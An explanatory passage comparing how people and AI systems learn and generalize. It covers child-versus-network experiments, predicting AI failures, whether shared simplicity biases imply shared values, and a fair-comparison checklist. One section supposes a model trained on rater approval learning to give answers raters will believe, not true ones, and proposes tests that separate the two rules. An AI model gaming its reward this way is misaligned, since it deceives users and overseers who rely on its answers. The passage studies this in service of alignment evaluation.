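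The comparison was not completely equal. When a pair had no label, the children heard only "Look at these!", but the network still received information about whether the two objects belonged together. It also went through the pictures 200 times, while the children saw each pair for six seconds. With 24 children and 18 combinations of conditions, the result for each combination came from only about eight children. The opposite patterns for size and shape are large enough to be convincing, but the smaller differences are not.

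### Predicting where a machine will fail

We can often judge a person's abilities from a few examples because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add two fractions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people apply the same reasoning to AI. When an AI failed a mathematics question that people find easy, they expected it to fail harder ones too, but its results did not follow how difficult people find the questions.

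Judging a machine from a few of its results can make people trust it too much or too little. Someone who watched KataGo win ordinary games of Go would have wrongly expected it to defend a surrounded ring of stones. Someone who saw a language model miscount five digits might not trust it to write a program that it could write well.

If a machine passes 300 randomly chosen cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of cases from the same source, because a machine that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. This calculation doesn't apply to cases from elsewhere, and testing more cases from the same source doesn't change that. When we test a person, we also use what we know about other people to judge how that person would do on cases from elsewhere.

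Human difficulty is still some guide to what will be hard for a machine, because reasoning models tend to use more tokens on problems that take people longer. Knowing the machine's own biases can be a better guide. McCoy and colleagues predicted many of GPT-4's mistakes from how it was trained, including some that few people would make.

### Whether shared biases imply shared values

Some people who work on AI safety hope that networks will generalize from examples of good behavior much as people do. One argument is that people and networks both tend to find simple solutions, so they may arrive at similar values if they also learn from similar examples.

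Critics reply that any learner that generalizes well from real data needs some preference for simplicity, whatever its values. In terms of Bayes' rule, the evidence is about equally likely either way:

$$\frac{P(\text{simplicity bias} \mid \text{human-like values})}{P(\text{simplicity bias} \mid \text{other values})} \approx 1$$

Finding a simplicity bias in a network should therefore hardly change our confidence that it shares our values.

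A preference for simple rules may also fail to select the intended one. Suppose developers reward a model when human raters judge its answers to be true. One rule that fits is "give true answers", and another is "give answers that the raters will believe". Both are short, and they agree whenever the raters are right. When the raters are wrong, following the second rule earns more reward, so the training data favor it.

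The more hopeful side has a better argument than the preference for simplicity that machines and people share. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and think is right, and training can also give networks more specific human biases, such as judging similarity as people do.

But a model can learn to predict what people value without acting on those values. People also hold very different values despite having similar brains, and some human values probably depend on drives, such as the wish for approval, that a network may not have. Specific similarities between people and networks therefore give some reason to expect similar behavior, but only tests in which the possible rules lead to different actions can show which rule a model follows. In the example with the raters, developers could ask questions that the raters reliably get wrong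 but the developers can answer correctly.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes standards for testing people in comparisons with machines. The questions below apply to both people and machines.

| What to check | Questions to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior experience | What did each learner know beforehand? Had it practiced similar tasks? | A model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles |
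| Input format | Can each learner use the information in the form it receives? Does a harmless change of format alter the result? | GPT-5.2 did worse on grid puzzles when symbols replaced numbers |
| Resources | How much time, memory, practice and help did each learner have, and how many attempts? | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its memory |
| Scoring | Does "human level" mean the best person, the median, or the median of those who succeeded? Does an average hide opposite strengths? | Children and a network averaged 84% and 81% but had trouble with different categories |
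| Rival rules | Which unintended rules would also pass? Does the test include cases where they give different answers? | Photographs of cows on beaches separate "cow" from "grass" |
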